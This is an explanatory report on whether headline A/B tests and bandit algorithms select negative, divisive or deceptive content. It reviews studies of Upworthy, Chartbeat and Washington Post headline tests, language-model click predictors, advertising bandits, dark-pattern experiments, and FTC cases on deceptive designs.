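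Still, about one in four winners of two-headline tests lost when the test was repeated. Hagar and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that the audience and the context matter a great deal. They may be right, but luck could produce the same number. In the 10 percent row above, 26 percent of the winners lose the second test even though readers' tastes never change. If Chartbeat's tests typically had many more than 54 clicks per headline, luck would explain fewer of the reversals, and changes in the audience would explain more. The repeated tests may also be an unusual sample, because editors are more likely to retest a result that looks doubtful.

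For a publisher, the winner's advantage will probably shrink when other readers see the headline, whether the first test was lucky or its readers were unusual. The difference matters more for whether bandits find manipulative content. Testing more readers from the same audience would correct for luck, but it wouldn't help if a misleading headline works on that audience and fails on the next.

### Can a fixed rule pick the winner?

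Hagar and colleagues checked whether certain kinds of wording win reliably enough for a publisher to follow a rule instead of running a test. They trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, on three quarters of their tests. They gave it 1,212 features of each headline and its setting, including length, parts of speech, sentiment, individual words and the website. In the remaining quarter, the model picked the winner in 61 percent of two-headline tests, 47 percent of three-headline tests and 40 percent of four-headline tests.

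A headline's text contains some information about whether it will win, but little of that information fits into a simple rule. Most of the useful features were word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and don't translate into advice for a writer. None of the useful features that are easy to interpret had a correlation with lift stronger than about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation. An editor who chose headlines by one of these features would do only slightly better than chance. Hagar and colleagues don't expect past results to yield general rules, so they advise newsrooms to keep testing.

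They also treat the 74 percent repeat rate as a rough ceiling on the accuracy of any text-based predictor, which is too low if luck causes much of the disagreement between runs. Suppose each run independently has an 85 percent chance of picking the better headline. Two runs would then agree about 74 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a predictor that always picked the better headline would match a single run 85 percent of the time.

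Newer predictors do much better, at least on Upworthy's headlines. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, left out the tests with suspect randomization, trained a small language model (8 billion parameters) on click counts from before October 2014, and tested it on later headlines. For each article, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, and the model picked the winner in 87 percent of these 2,892 pairs. Across all the test articles, including those with no clear difference, it picked the top headline 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

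The 87 percent isn't directly comparable with the 61 percent for Chartbeat, because Jung and An used one publisher with a distinctive style and chose pairs that were easy to tell apart. Even a simple classifier based on counts of words and two-word phrases got 69 percent of these pairs right. But the improvement from 69 to 87 percent on the same pairs shows that a stronger model can find patterns in wording that simpler methods miss.

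Those patterns also seem to have mostly held among Upworthy's readers for two years. Jung and An trained a simpler classifier only on headlines from before late June 2013 and tested it on headlines from 2015. It was 73 percent accurate, versus 76 percent for the version trained on all the earlier data, and more than half of that difference came from having less training data.

Judging headlines without click data is harder. When Jung and An asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 which headline in each pair had the higher click rate, it was right 72 percent of the time. The untrained version of their small model, asked which headline it would click on, was right 54 percent of the time. People may do no better than the small model. Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked them to choose the catchier one. Their 4,571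 responses were about as accurate as guessing.

A plain bandit, which starts afresh with every article, can do without such knowledge because it measures each headline directly.

### How much a bandit adds

A fixed A/B test can also find better headlines, so a bandit's own contribution is the clicks it gains beyond such a test. In the Yahoo simulations, Mao and colleagues' bandit got 3.7 percent more clicks than the A/B test, and roughly 3 points of that gain came in the first hour, while the A/B test was still running. Most of the gain therefore came from showing weak headlines less often during the test, and only a little from choosing better headlines afterwards. The result depends on how well the simulated readers resemble real ones.

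The extra clicks a bandit collects during a test aren't always worth the wait for a clear result. BuzzFeed replaced its bandit for headlines and thumbnail images with A/B tests because some experiments took more than 12 hours and it wanted to post the winner on Facebook quickly. The bandit got more clicks on the site during a test, but A/B tests produced a clear result sooner because they showed the weaker versions as often as the stronger ones.

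Ye and colleagues' system, LOLA, tries to speed up the learning. It starts from a common bandit rule called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. Where Thompson sampling draws random numbers, UCB gives each headline an optimistic score and always shows the one with the highest score:

$$U_1=\frac{c}{n}+0.08\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

Here c is the headline's clicks, n is its views and t is the number of views for all the headlines together. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the headline gets more views. LOLA calculates a further score, which adds 1,000 imaginary views at the click rate p that a language model predicted from the text:

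$$U_2=\frac{c+1000p}{n+1000}+0.08\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+1000}}$$

LOLA then uses the lower of the two scores. Suppose that after 400 views across all headlines, one headline has 2 clicks from 100 views, and the language model predicted a rate of 1 percent. The plain bandit gives this headline a score of 4.0 percent, mostly because it has so few views. LOLA gives it 1.7 percent and is less likely to show it again. Taking the lower score also helps when the language model overestimates a bad headline, because real clicks can still bring its score down.

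Ye and colleagues used 17,681 Upworthy tests in which only the headline varied. They trained and tuned the system on most of them and simulated readers for the rest. Their fixed test spent the first 20 percent of the views comparing headlines evenly, then showed the leader. The table gives the extra clicks that each method collected compared with that test:

| Views available per headline | Plain bandit | Language model alone | LOLA |
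|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1.6% | +8.6% | +8.7% |
| 200 | +3.0% | +6.3% | +8.2% |
| 400 | +1.7% | +2.7% | +5.8% |
| 1,000 | +2.8% | 0% | +5.1% |

With 50 views per headline, the average headline gets less than one click, and the plain bandit's small advantage could easily be due to chance. The language model does well here because it has already learned from thousands of other tests. By 1,000 views, the plain bandit has overtaken the model because, unlike the model, it can correct its mistakes. LOLA still does best because it uses both what the model learned from earlier tests and the clicks in the current one.

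The simulation probably makes methods that learn from clicks look better than they are. Ye and colleagues treated each headline's measured click rate as its true rate because Upworthy had shown each headline to many people. But the average headline in their data had only about 48 clicks, so chance would make its measured rate vary by about 14 percent. Some headlines that had been lucky at Upworthy became truly better in the simulation, and a bandit could gain clicks by finding them. The language model couldn't predict that luck from the text. Their data also span the months of the randomization fault, when equally good headlines could have had quite different click rates.

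## Do winning headlines rely on anger, fear or deception?

Counting clicks does find better headlines. Researchers have often compared the wording of winning and losing headlines at Upworthy, and have used Chartbeat's records to do the same for several hundred other news sites. At Upworthy, headlines with negative wording got slightly more clicks, and those expressing hostility towards other groups had a larger advantage. Angry words made no clear difference, and headlines with words about fear got fewer clicks. None of these studies checked whether the winning headlines misled anyone.

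### Negative words at Upworthy

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues counted positive and negative words in headlines with LIWC, a widely used dictionary that sorts words by emotional tone. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, so they couldn't pick an analysis to suit the result. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, 205 million views and an average click rate of 1.39 percent.

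In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent, both in relative terms. At a base rate of 1.39 percent, 100,000 views produce 1,390 clicks, and one negative word adds about 32 more. An average Upworthy arm gained about one click from a negative word, while chance moved its count by about seven. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, a single test would need about 2.1 million views per headline to detect the effect.

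An advantage this small barely changes which headlines win. Suppose four headlines compete, their true click rates vary by 20 percent, and one has an extra negative word. In tests of Upworthy's size, that headline would win about 27 percent of the time instead of 25. Even with no noise, it would win only 28 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, a site that always kept the best of four headlines would go from about 0.39 negative words per headline to about 0.43. Few readers would notice one more negative word in every 24 headlines.

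Headline length affected clicks more than negative wording did. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of a click by about 4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the same increase in the share of negative words. At click rates this low, odds and rates change by nearly the same percentage. Upworthy's readers favoured negative words even though the site marketed itself as a source of positive news. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy.

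A dictionary counts words regardless of context. The second most common "positive" word in these headlines was "pretty", which is positive in "a pretty garden" but not in "pretty awful". In *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) reproduced the original results, then used two large language models to rate the tone of the headlines. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive headlines no longer drew fewer. In *Response to Replication Report* (2025), Robertson and her co-authors stressed that the main claim, about negative language, had held up in every version of the analysis. That's true, but the claim about positive words now looks doubtful.

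Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also found no clear effect of positive words. They compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair written for the same article and shown with the same image in the same week. Their regression estimates how the presence of certain words changes the odds that a headline is the better of its pair. Converted into percentages, the estimates look like this:

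| Words in the headline | Chance of beating a similar headline without them |
|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 56% |
| "he", "she", "it" | 55% |
| Negative emotion | 54% |
| "a", "an" | 53% |
| "they", "them" | 52% |
| Positive emotion | 49% (not distinguishable from 50%) |
| "we", "us", "our" | 46% |

By this measure, a negative word helps about as much as the word "she". A model that used all these features, plus length and readability, picked the better headline 54.4 percent of the time. The language model that Jung and An trained on click counts did far better, though on pairs that were easier to tell apart. So most of what makes one Upworthy headline beat another must be something other than negative words.

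### Anger, fear, sadness and joy

Sad, frightening and infuriating headlines are all negative, so Robertson and colleagues also tested specific emotions, using a second dictionary that links words to each one. They predicted that anger, fear and sadness would attract clicks and that joy would repel them. Half of the predictions came true:

| Emotion | Predicted effect on clicks | Change in the odds of a click |
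|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | +0.7% |
| Anger | More | None detected |
| Fear | More | −0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer | −0.9% |

Each figure shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of words linked to that emotion. For anger, the 99 percent confidence interval ran from about −0.3 to +0.2 percent. Robertson and colleagues call this result inconclusive because they had decided in advance to count only effects within 0.1 percent of zero as no effect. But even the top of the interval is a very small gain.

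Angry words in a headline don't always make readers angry. One of Upworthy's headlines about marijuana said a man's opinions would make both sides angry. That describes other people's anger, and might only make a reader curious. The headline's click rate was 0.79 percent, lower than the 0.94 percent for one that coyly referred to the numbers 4 and 20. A calm description of an injustice can also enrage people. Robertson and colleagues say their method can't show what readers felt.

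The evidence on outrage is mixed. In an exploratory analysis of 24 combinations of emotions, headlines that scored high on outrage, defined as a mixture of anger and surprise, drew more clicks. With that many combinations and no prior hypothesis, some positive results could be luck. The dictionary's scores for surprise also matched human judgments much less well than its scores for the four emotions above.

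By contrast, increasing the share of moral words by one standard deviation lowered the odds of a click by about 2.4 percent, a larger change than the increase negative words produced. Negative words also raised the odds less when a headline contained moral words. If outrage is anger at a moral wrong, headlines that described the wrong in moral terms seem to have put Upworthy's readers off.

Earlier research had linked anger and fear to sharing, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that this explains why their predictions failed. People click in private, but they share in front of friends and may want to show which side they are on. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and finds that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. The study compares different articles, not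 different headlines for the same article, so people may have shared the bad news because it mattered more. If negativity increases sharing more than clicking, a bandit rewarded for shares would choose harsher headlines than one rewarded for clicks, even from the same pool.

### Hostility towards other groups

Language about group identity may attract more clicks than negative language. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen et al., 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for both. Negativity alone raised the click rate by 4.3 percent, identity language alone by 5.9 percent, and the two together by 9.9 percent, close to the sum of their separate effects.

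Negativity about an out-group, a group the readers don't belong to, raised clicks by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about the readers' own group.

At a base rate of 1.39 percent, a gain of 14.1 percent means about 196 extra clicks per 100,000 views. On the assumptions used earlier, a headline with this advantage would win about 42 percent of four-way tests, compared with 25 percent by chance. If a site ran thousands of tests, attacks on out-groups would make up a noticeably larger share of its published headlines than of the pool its writers supplied. The bandit would not need a list of the groups readers dislike, because if the pool contained attacks on several groups, the ones that suited the audience would get more clicks.

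This is the strongest evidence from headline tests that simple selection favours divisive content, but it comes from one publisher and doesn't show how many of the attacks were unfair. For example, a headline about a company that poisoned a river is negative about an out-group for nearly every reader, but it may be accurate.

### Hundreds of other news sites

Upworthy had an unusual style and an unusual audience, so its results may not apply to ordinary news. Hagar and colleagues measured how strongly several features of a headline went together with its lift across their 140,918 Chartbeat tests:

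| Feature | Correlation with lift |
|---|---|
| The word "this" | 0.052 |
| The word "here" | 0.045 |
| Surprise | 0.042 |
| Share of very common words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.034 |
| Conflict | −0.003 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Number of characters | −0.020 |
| Average word length | −0.026 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.028 |

The minus sign for sentiment means that more negative headlines did better, as at Upworthy, but a correlation of 0.028 is tiny. If you drew two headlines at random from the whole collection, the more negative one would have the higher lift about 51 percent of the time. The figure is probably a little higher for two headlines about the same article, because differences in how grim the articles' subjects are can't affect lift. Words about conflict, a traditional ingredient of news, made no detectable difference.

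*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint covering more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, reports that negative language had no effect on average. Results differed greatly between platforms, with negative headlines doing better on some and worse on others. Angry language also had no detectable effect on average.

These tests also come from Chartbeat and probably overlap with Hagar and colleagues' collection. One likely reason the small advantage for negative headlines disappeared is that the two analyses weight sites differently. Half of the sites in Hagar and colleagues' data had run 19 tests or fewer, while a couple had run tens of thousands. Their correlation gives every headline equal weight, so it mostly describes the readers of a few busy sites. The preprint's statistical model allows the effect to differ by site and then averages over sites. How much sites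 differ is less certain, because a few click rates lie more than 80 standard deviations from the model's predictions, and such outliers can make sites look more different than they are.

### Credible news or fun?

The preprint's five experiments, with 8,369 participants in total, were designed to explain why platforms differ. The idea behind them came partly from an exercise in which 400 people sorted news sites into groups and described their goals when reading each group. Only 16 percent described a goal clearly, but nearly all of those people wanted either credible information or enjoyment.

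In the experiments, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to read an article. The researchers varied two features of the headlines, negative tone (harsh judgment) and negative emotion (words for feelings such as fear or frustration). A neutral headline reported that Congress had passed a budget in a close vote after intense discussions. In the version with both features, Congress reeked of "Chaos and Contempt" and the budget scraped by "Amid Rage".

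1. The first experiment measured readers' mood, their neuroticism and how far they relied on reason over feeling, in case any of these changed the response to negative headlines.
2. The second, with 1,790 people, separated the site from the reader. Some participants imagined visiting a trustworthy news site or an entertaining one. Others imagined that they themselves were looking for reliable news or for fun. The rest chose whichever kind of site or goal suited them.
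3. The third added six questions about manipulation, such as whether the headline seemed like a trick to get people to click.
4. The fourth used weightier subjects, vaccine safety and students' mental health.
5. The fifth showed Democrats and Republicans headlines that favoured each party, then asked how warmly they felt towards the parties.

People who wanted credible news suspected that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them, and they were less willing to read the articles, even on important subjects. The same wording may have made the headlines more appealing to people who wanted enjoyment. According to an earlier version of *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, the experiments didn't support two rival explanations, that sites publish different kinds of content or that readers expect different things from particular sites. Instead, sites seem to attract audiences with different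 goals. When another experiment varied only anger, the effect again depended on whether the reader cared about credibility. In the political experiment, negative emotion increased hostility between the parties, while a negative tone reduced partisan favouritism among people who wanted credible news.

These findings plausibly explain the differences between sites, but they don't prove that explanation. People who have just been asked to imagine looking for reliable news may feel that the lurid headline is the wrong answer, but might still click on it at home. The experiments also didn't measure the goals of the people who visited the 398 platforms.

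For a bandit, the differences between sites matter more than the average. The same bandit could favour harsh headlines on a site whose visitors want entertainment and calm ones on a site whose visitors want reliable news. A worldwide average of zero could therefore hide considerable selection for negativity on some sites and against it on others.

### Simple words win too

Some winning features have nothing to do with manipulation. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 headline tests that the Washington Post ran between March 2021 and December 2022. Chartbeat used Thompson sampling for these tests, so they are direct evidence of what a bandit selects at a serious newspaper. The researchers scored each headline for simplicity, based on how common its words are, its readability, its informality and its length, then compared the simplest and most complex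 headlines in each test.

Simpler headlines drew more clicks. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in click rate was 0.055 at the Washington Post and 0.022 in 22,664 tests from Upworthy. These correlations are as small as those for surprise and sentiment. The Upworthy result is also less certain, because Gligorić and colleagues found no clear effect of readability there. But headlines that were easier to read also drew more clicks in the wider Chartbeat data. Of more than sixty features in the preprint's analysis of those data, ease of reading had by far the clearest link with clicks.

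Headline length has no consistent effect. Longer headlines did better at Upworthy, slightly worse across Chartbeat's sites, and no differently at the Washington Post.

Shulman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 524 people read ten headlines and chose one to read further. When the target headlines were in simple language, 177 participants chose a target and 78 chose a control. When the targets were in complex language, 113 chose a target and 141 chose a control. A few minutes later, participants were also better at recognizing phrases from the simple headlines, which suggests that they had read them more carefully. Simple wording therefore seems to help readers take in a headline, not to bypass their judgment.

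Professional writers, including journalists, showed no preference for the simple headlines in the same experiment. Newsrooms may underestimate how much their readers value simple wording, and expert advice may not correct them. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky tested wording features that earlier research and industry guides had identified as important. These features did affect clicks at Upworthy, but the research and guides were not always useful for predicting whether a feature would help or hurt.

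### Withheld information and deception

The two words with the highest correlations in the Chartbeat data, "this" and "here", often appear in forward references, which point to something the reader can find out only later, usually by clicking. Examples are "This is how much your house is worth" and "Here's why your train is late". Upworthy built its style on a similar device, the curiosity gap, in which a headline raises a question and withholds the answer.

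Pronouns can have the same effect. The marijuana headline began "What He Has To Say About Pot", so readers had to click to learn who "he" was. This may partly explain why "he" and "she" helped headlines in Gligorić and colleagues' comparison, but it can't be the whole reason, because many headlines name the person before using the pronoun.

A headline can withhold a fact without deceiving anyone. "Here's how to claim your tax refund" leaves out the method, but it is deceptive only if the article never explains it. A count of forward references can't separate honest headlines from deceptive ones, so the correlations for "this" and "here" show that clickbait phrasing has a slight advantage, but not that deception does.

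Readers don't seem to object much to forward references. In research by the Engaging News Project, an American group that studies news audiences, people reacted no differently to headlines that used them than to traditional ones. They disliked headlines phrased as questions more and expected less of the articles.

The word-counting studies can't show whether deception helps a headline win, because a false headline can be cheerful, calm and simple. To find out, people who don't know the click counts would have to compare each headline with its article.

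The preprint's results on suspicion suggest that selecting headlines by clicks may filter out obvious manipulation but not hidden manipulation. Readers who want credible news avoid headlines that seem manipulative, so a bandit serving them would tend to drop lurid exaggeration. But it would not penalize a misleading headline that looked trustworthy, because it counts the click before the reader has seen the article.

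Readers may learn to distrust a style over time. Upworthy's click rates fell substantially as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its clickbait worked best while it was new. Changes in the site's traffic or page design could also have caused the decline. If readers were tiring of the style, a bandit would have been slow to reveal it, because it compares headlines only with others in the same test. When every headline in a test uses the same formula, they all lose clicks together and the bandit still picks a winner.

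## What has testing found in ads, web design and fundraising?

Headline tests vary a line of text and count clicks. Companies and political campaigns test advertisements, order pages and requests for money in the same way, but the reward is often a purchase or a donation. Most changes they test make little or no difference. Some of the largest recorded effects come from page designs that make it hard to refuse, and US regulators have accused companies of keeping deceptive versions because they had measured the benefit.

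### Most changes to a website do nothing

In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing service. They estimate that about 70 percent of the effects were truly zero. Among results significant at the usual 5 percent level, 18 to 25 percent were false discoveries, meaning that the change made no difference. At the looser 10 percent level, 28 to 37 percent were false discoveries.

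Berman and Van den Bulte conclude that false discoveries come mainly from the shortage of real effects, and that larger tests would only partly help. Suppose that companies test 1,000 changes and 700 of them do nothing. At the 5 percent level, about 35 of those 700 will look significant by chance. If the tests also detect half of the 300 real effects, 35 of the 185 significant results (19 percent) will be false. If larger tests detected all 300 real effects, 35 of the 335 significant results (10 percent) would still be false.

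A false discovery hurts a company only if the company then stops looking for a better page. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) estimate that such a company misses an expected improvement of 1.95 percent. About three quarters of the measured improvements in their data were smaller than that, which suggests that ordinary gains are small.

They also found that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90 percent confidence. *A meta-analytic investigation of 𝑝-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) reports little or no sign of this habit in 2,482 tests on a different service, used by 245 online shops. The median test drew about 37,800 visits, and the median purchase rate was 4.3 percent of visits. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, a two-version test with those figures can reliably detect only a relative difference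 of about 14 percent or more. The typical test ended with a difference that chance could easily explain.

*An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices* links larger effects to price promotions and to changes on the pages that list products. A discount wins because customers like paying less, so a large effect need not involve manipulation.

### A bandit for a bank's advertisements

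In *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments* (2017), Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader describe a live bandit they ran for a large American bank seeking applications for savings accounts. The bank's agency had prepared four advertising concepts in three sizes. Over 62 days in the summer of 2012, the campaign showed these ads more than 750 million times on 59 websites. The researchers randomly assigned 80 percent of the showings to a version of Thompson sampling, which changed its allocation about once a week. In the other 20 percent, the control group, every concept kept an equal share.

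The bandit produced 8 percent more customers per showing than the equal split, or about 240 customers on top of 3,000. The bank paid nothing extra for them because it had already bought the advertising space.

That estimate is less certain than the size of the campaign suggests, because very few showings led to an application. The equal split brought in about 4.4 customers per million showings, a figure the researchers rescaled slightly to protect the bank's data. At that rate, the control group's 150 million showings would have produced only about 660 customers. The comparison would then have a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points from chance alone, so the true gain could be much smaller or much larger than 8 percent.

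The bank's bandit also used more information than a plain one does. It estimated how well each concept did on each website, and drew on data from the other websites when a site had little. In simulations by Schwartz and colleagues, a plain bandit that lumped all the websites together gained only about 3 percent, while a separate bandit for each website gained 10 percent. But these simulations, like those on Upworthy's headlines, treated measured rates as true ones, even though the average combination of website and advertisement had only about six customers.

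Since the researchers concealed what the four concepts were, their study is evidence about selection only. It doesn't reveal what kind of advertisement won.

### Why advertisers count clicks

A bank cares about customers more than clicks, and the advertisement that gets the most clicks may not bring in the most customers. Schwartz and colleagues calculated that optimizing for clicks instead of applications would have cut new customers by about 10 percent. That loss would roughly cancel the bandit's gain.

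Advertisers often count clicks because an ad's effect on sales is so hard to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) studied 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for return on investment (profit as a percentage of the advertising's cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide. A typical experiment therefore could not distinguish a 50 percent loss from a 50 percent profit. According to the World Bank's blog, only 10 of the experiments were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect. Only three could distinguish a return of zero from a return of 50 percent.

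Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of individual sales is commonly about 10 times the mean. An advertisement costs so little per person that it can pay for itself if it raises sales by 2 percent. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, detecting that increase would take about 4 million people in each group.

Clicks are nearly as noisy as sales, with a standard deviation about 8 times the mean at a click rate of 1.5 percent, but versions of an advertisement can differ much more in the clicks they draw. An advertisement causes all of its own clicks, and a better version might easily draw 20 percent more, a difference that takes only about 26,000 people per version to detect. Most purchases in a sales experiment would have happened without the advertisement, so even a good one changes the total only slightly.

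A misleading advertisement can therefore keep running for a long time. If it attracts clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the actual offer, it will score well on clicks, and the sales figures will usually be too noisy to show that choosing it was a mistake.

### Screens that make refusing hard

Page designs can have much larger effects than wording. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make, for example by hiding the button that declines an offer. Under California's privacy law, a design is a dark pattern if it has the "substantial effect" of impairing people's autonomy or choice. That seems to cover a design that an algorithm selected by counting responses, even if nobody meant to trick anyone.

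In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on samples chosen to resemble American adults who use the internet. Participants first spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. They then read that an algorithm had identified them as unusually concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan. It would be free at first and then have a monthly fee, but they could cancel at any time. The plan did not exist, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

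The researchers randomly divided the participants among three designs:

1. The control group had a straightforward choice to accept or decline.
2. In the mild version, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, or "Other options". People who chose the other options could refuse only by agreeing that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history.
3. The aggressive version began with the same two screens. People who still refused then had to get through up to three screens of information about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. A final question asked them to confirm, and the answer "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

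| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Expressed anger | Quit the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | 5.7% | – |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive version nearly quadrupled it. By comparison, one extra negative word raised Upworthy's click rate by 2.3 percent.

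A simple optimizer can easily find effects this large. By the rule of thumb, distinguishing the mild dark pattern from the control takes about 110 people per version, whereas detecting a 10 percent difference between two headlines takes about 113,000. If a site showed the mild dark pattern and the control to only 50 people each and kept the design with more acceptances, it would choose the dark pattern about 97 percent of the time.

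A bandit rewarded for acceptances would choose the aggressive version, because its acceptance rate was 37 percent, against 25 percent for the mild version, even when everyone who quit is counted as a refusal. The anger wouldn't appear in the bandit's counts. Per 100 people, the aggressive version brought 12 more acceptances than the mild one and made about 10 more people quit. A company that also cared about the people it drove away might therefore choose the mild version, which would be better if losing a person cost the company more than about one and a quarter times what an acceptance was worth.

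Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the more insidious kind because they raised acceptance without causing noticeable anger. Complaints and lost customers would therefore give a company little reason to remove them.

### Why the effects are larger than those of wording

Most people scroll past a headline, and a better one has to make them want to read the article. A sign-up screen interrupts people, so everyone has to respond. Designers can change how much effort it takes to refuse, or what the company counts as a refusal, without making the offer more attractive.

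The second experiment had 3,777 participants. After some of them had made their choice, the researchers asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the free plan. A third of those asked (33.4 percent) answered yes, which counted as accepting it. Only half of the people who answered yes later said they had accepted. The other half did not know what they had agreed to, but a bandit would have recorded them as successes.

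Price also made little difference. The researchers randomly set the monthly fee after the free period at $8.99 or $38.99. Acceptance was 19.8 percent at the low price and 17.3 percent at the high one, a gap that could be due to chance. Many people may have been counting on the free month, since 73.7 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz thinks this figure probably overstates how many would actually cancel.

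The extra acceptances came disproportionately from people with less education. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 percent among people with a high school diploma or less, and from 17.8 to 22 percent among those with a bachelor's or graduate degree. An optimizer with no data on education would still have favoured designs that worked best on less educated people.

These numbers may be too high for real purchases. People who want to finish a survey have little reason to keep declining through several screens, and they might be more careful when spending their own money. The comparison with headlines is also uneven, because Luguri and Strahilevitz compared manipulative designs with a deliberately neutral one, while editors usually test several headlines that are all meant to attract attention.

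A field experiment on cookie notices supports the idea that extra effort matters more than appearance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) asked people to install a browser extension that randomly changed the consent notices they saw online. Hiding the consent options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. Even without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time, so there was less room for an increase than in the data protection experiment.

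Strahilevitz classifies trick questions and false claims of scarcity as dark patterns that usually involve fraud, and obstruction and nagging as ones that rarely or never do. Obstruction can still bypass people's judgment, because someone who has already decided to refuse may give in just to avoid another screen.

### Fundraising emails and pre-checked boxes

Political campaigns in the United States send huge numbers of fundraising emails, and they can test each one on part of their list before sending it to the rest. According to NPR's *Bill Wants to Meet You* (2015), Barack Obama's 2012 campaign tested between 12 and 18 versions of nearly every email. The maximum gain from picking the best version would be about three quarters larger with 18 versions than with four, if the versions varied equally in both cases.

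Subject lines that do well often look like notes from a friend. NPR reported that four of the five most-read emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign in November 2015 had the subject "dinner!". The readership figures came from an email marketing firm, and the emails may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that the subject line was the cause.

Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 election cycle. They looked for six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive people directly, for example by formatting the sender's name so the message appears to continue an earlier conversation. The median active sender used these in 5 percent of its emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, rely on curiosity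 or pressure, and the median active sender used them in 37 percent.

Mathur and colleagues collected the emails from several places in the United States, which allowed them to show that senders refine the tactics through A/B tests. However, they could see only which versions a campaign tried, not how many people opened each one. The tests might have led campaigns to use clickbait heavily, or campaigns might have started with clickbait and used the tests to choose among different kinds.

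Opening an email does a person little harm. The harm is greater if the message then misleads them about money, as in Mathur and colleagues' example of false promises to match donations.

Donald Trump's 2020 campaign used a design much closer to the sign-up screens. Its online donation pages included an already ticked box that made a gift recur, at first every month and later every week, unless donors noticed the box and unticked it. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Trump's campaign and its allied committees refunded more than a tenth of the money they raised through their main online payment service in 2020, compared with about 2 percent for Joe Biden's side.

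Those refunds suggest that many people had not meant to give again, although donors ask for refunds for other reasons too. Because refunds arrive weeks after the donation, a bandit rewarded for donations on the day they came in would have favoured the ticked box. It would have corrected for the refunds only if somebody subtracted them from its reward. The refund figures don't show whether the campaign tested the box or used it without testing.

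### Did a test choose the deceptive version?

Experiments like those of Luguri and Strahilevitz show only that a design works, which can be true even if no company has tested it. Evidence such as Mathur and colleagues' emails shows that real senders tested manipulative tactics, but a company may test a design that it would have used anyway. To show that a test caused a company to adopt or keep a deceptive version, investigators need records of the company's decisions.

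Strahilevitz argues that dark patterns have spread because they work. That is plausible, but a design can also spread because designers copy one another without running new tests. Court cases offer better evidence because regulators can demand companies' internal documents.

The clearest example is Credit Karma, an American company that shows its members offers of loans and credit cards. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2022), the company told people they were "pre-approved" for offers when they were not. In Credit Karma's A/B tests, "pre-approved" had drawn more clicks than a version that said people had "excellent" odds of approval. The FTC alleges that the company deliberately emphasized the claim and rejected other descriptions of the offers. About a third of the people who applied were turned down, according to LexBlog, and an application can lower a person's credit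 score.

Here the test compared a false statement with a more modest one, and the false one got more clicks. The click counts also didn't capture the harm, because people learned they weren't pre-approved only after they had clicked and applied. If the FTC's account is right, the test at least helped keep the false claim in use.

The FTC's case against Amazon concerns the sign-up and cancellation pages for Prime, the company's paid membership. Joining took two clicks. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC's original 2023 complaint alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and even undid changes that they knew would reduce unintended sign-ups, because those changes would also hurt the company's finances. The *Amended Complaint* (2023) makes a similar allegation about attempts to simplify cancellation.

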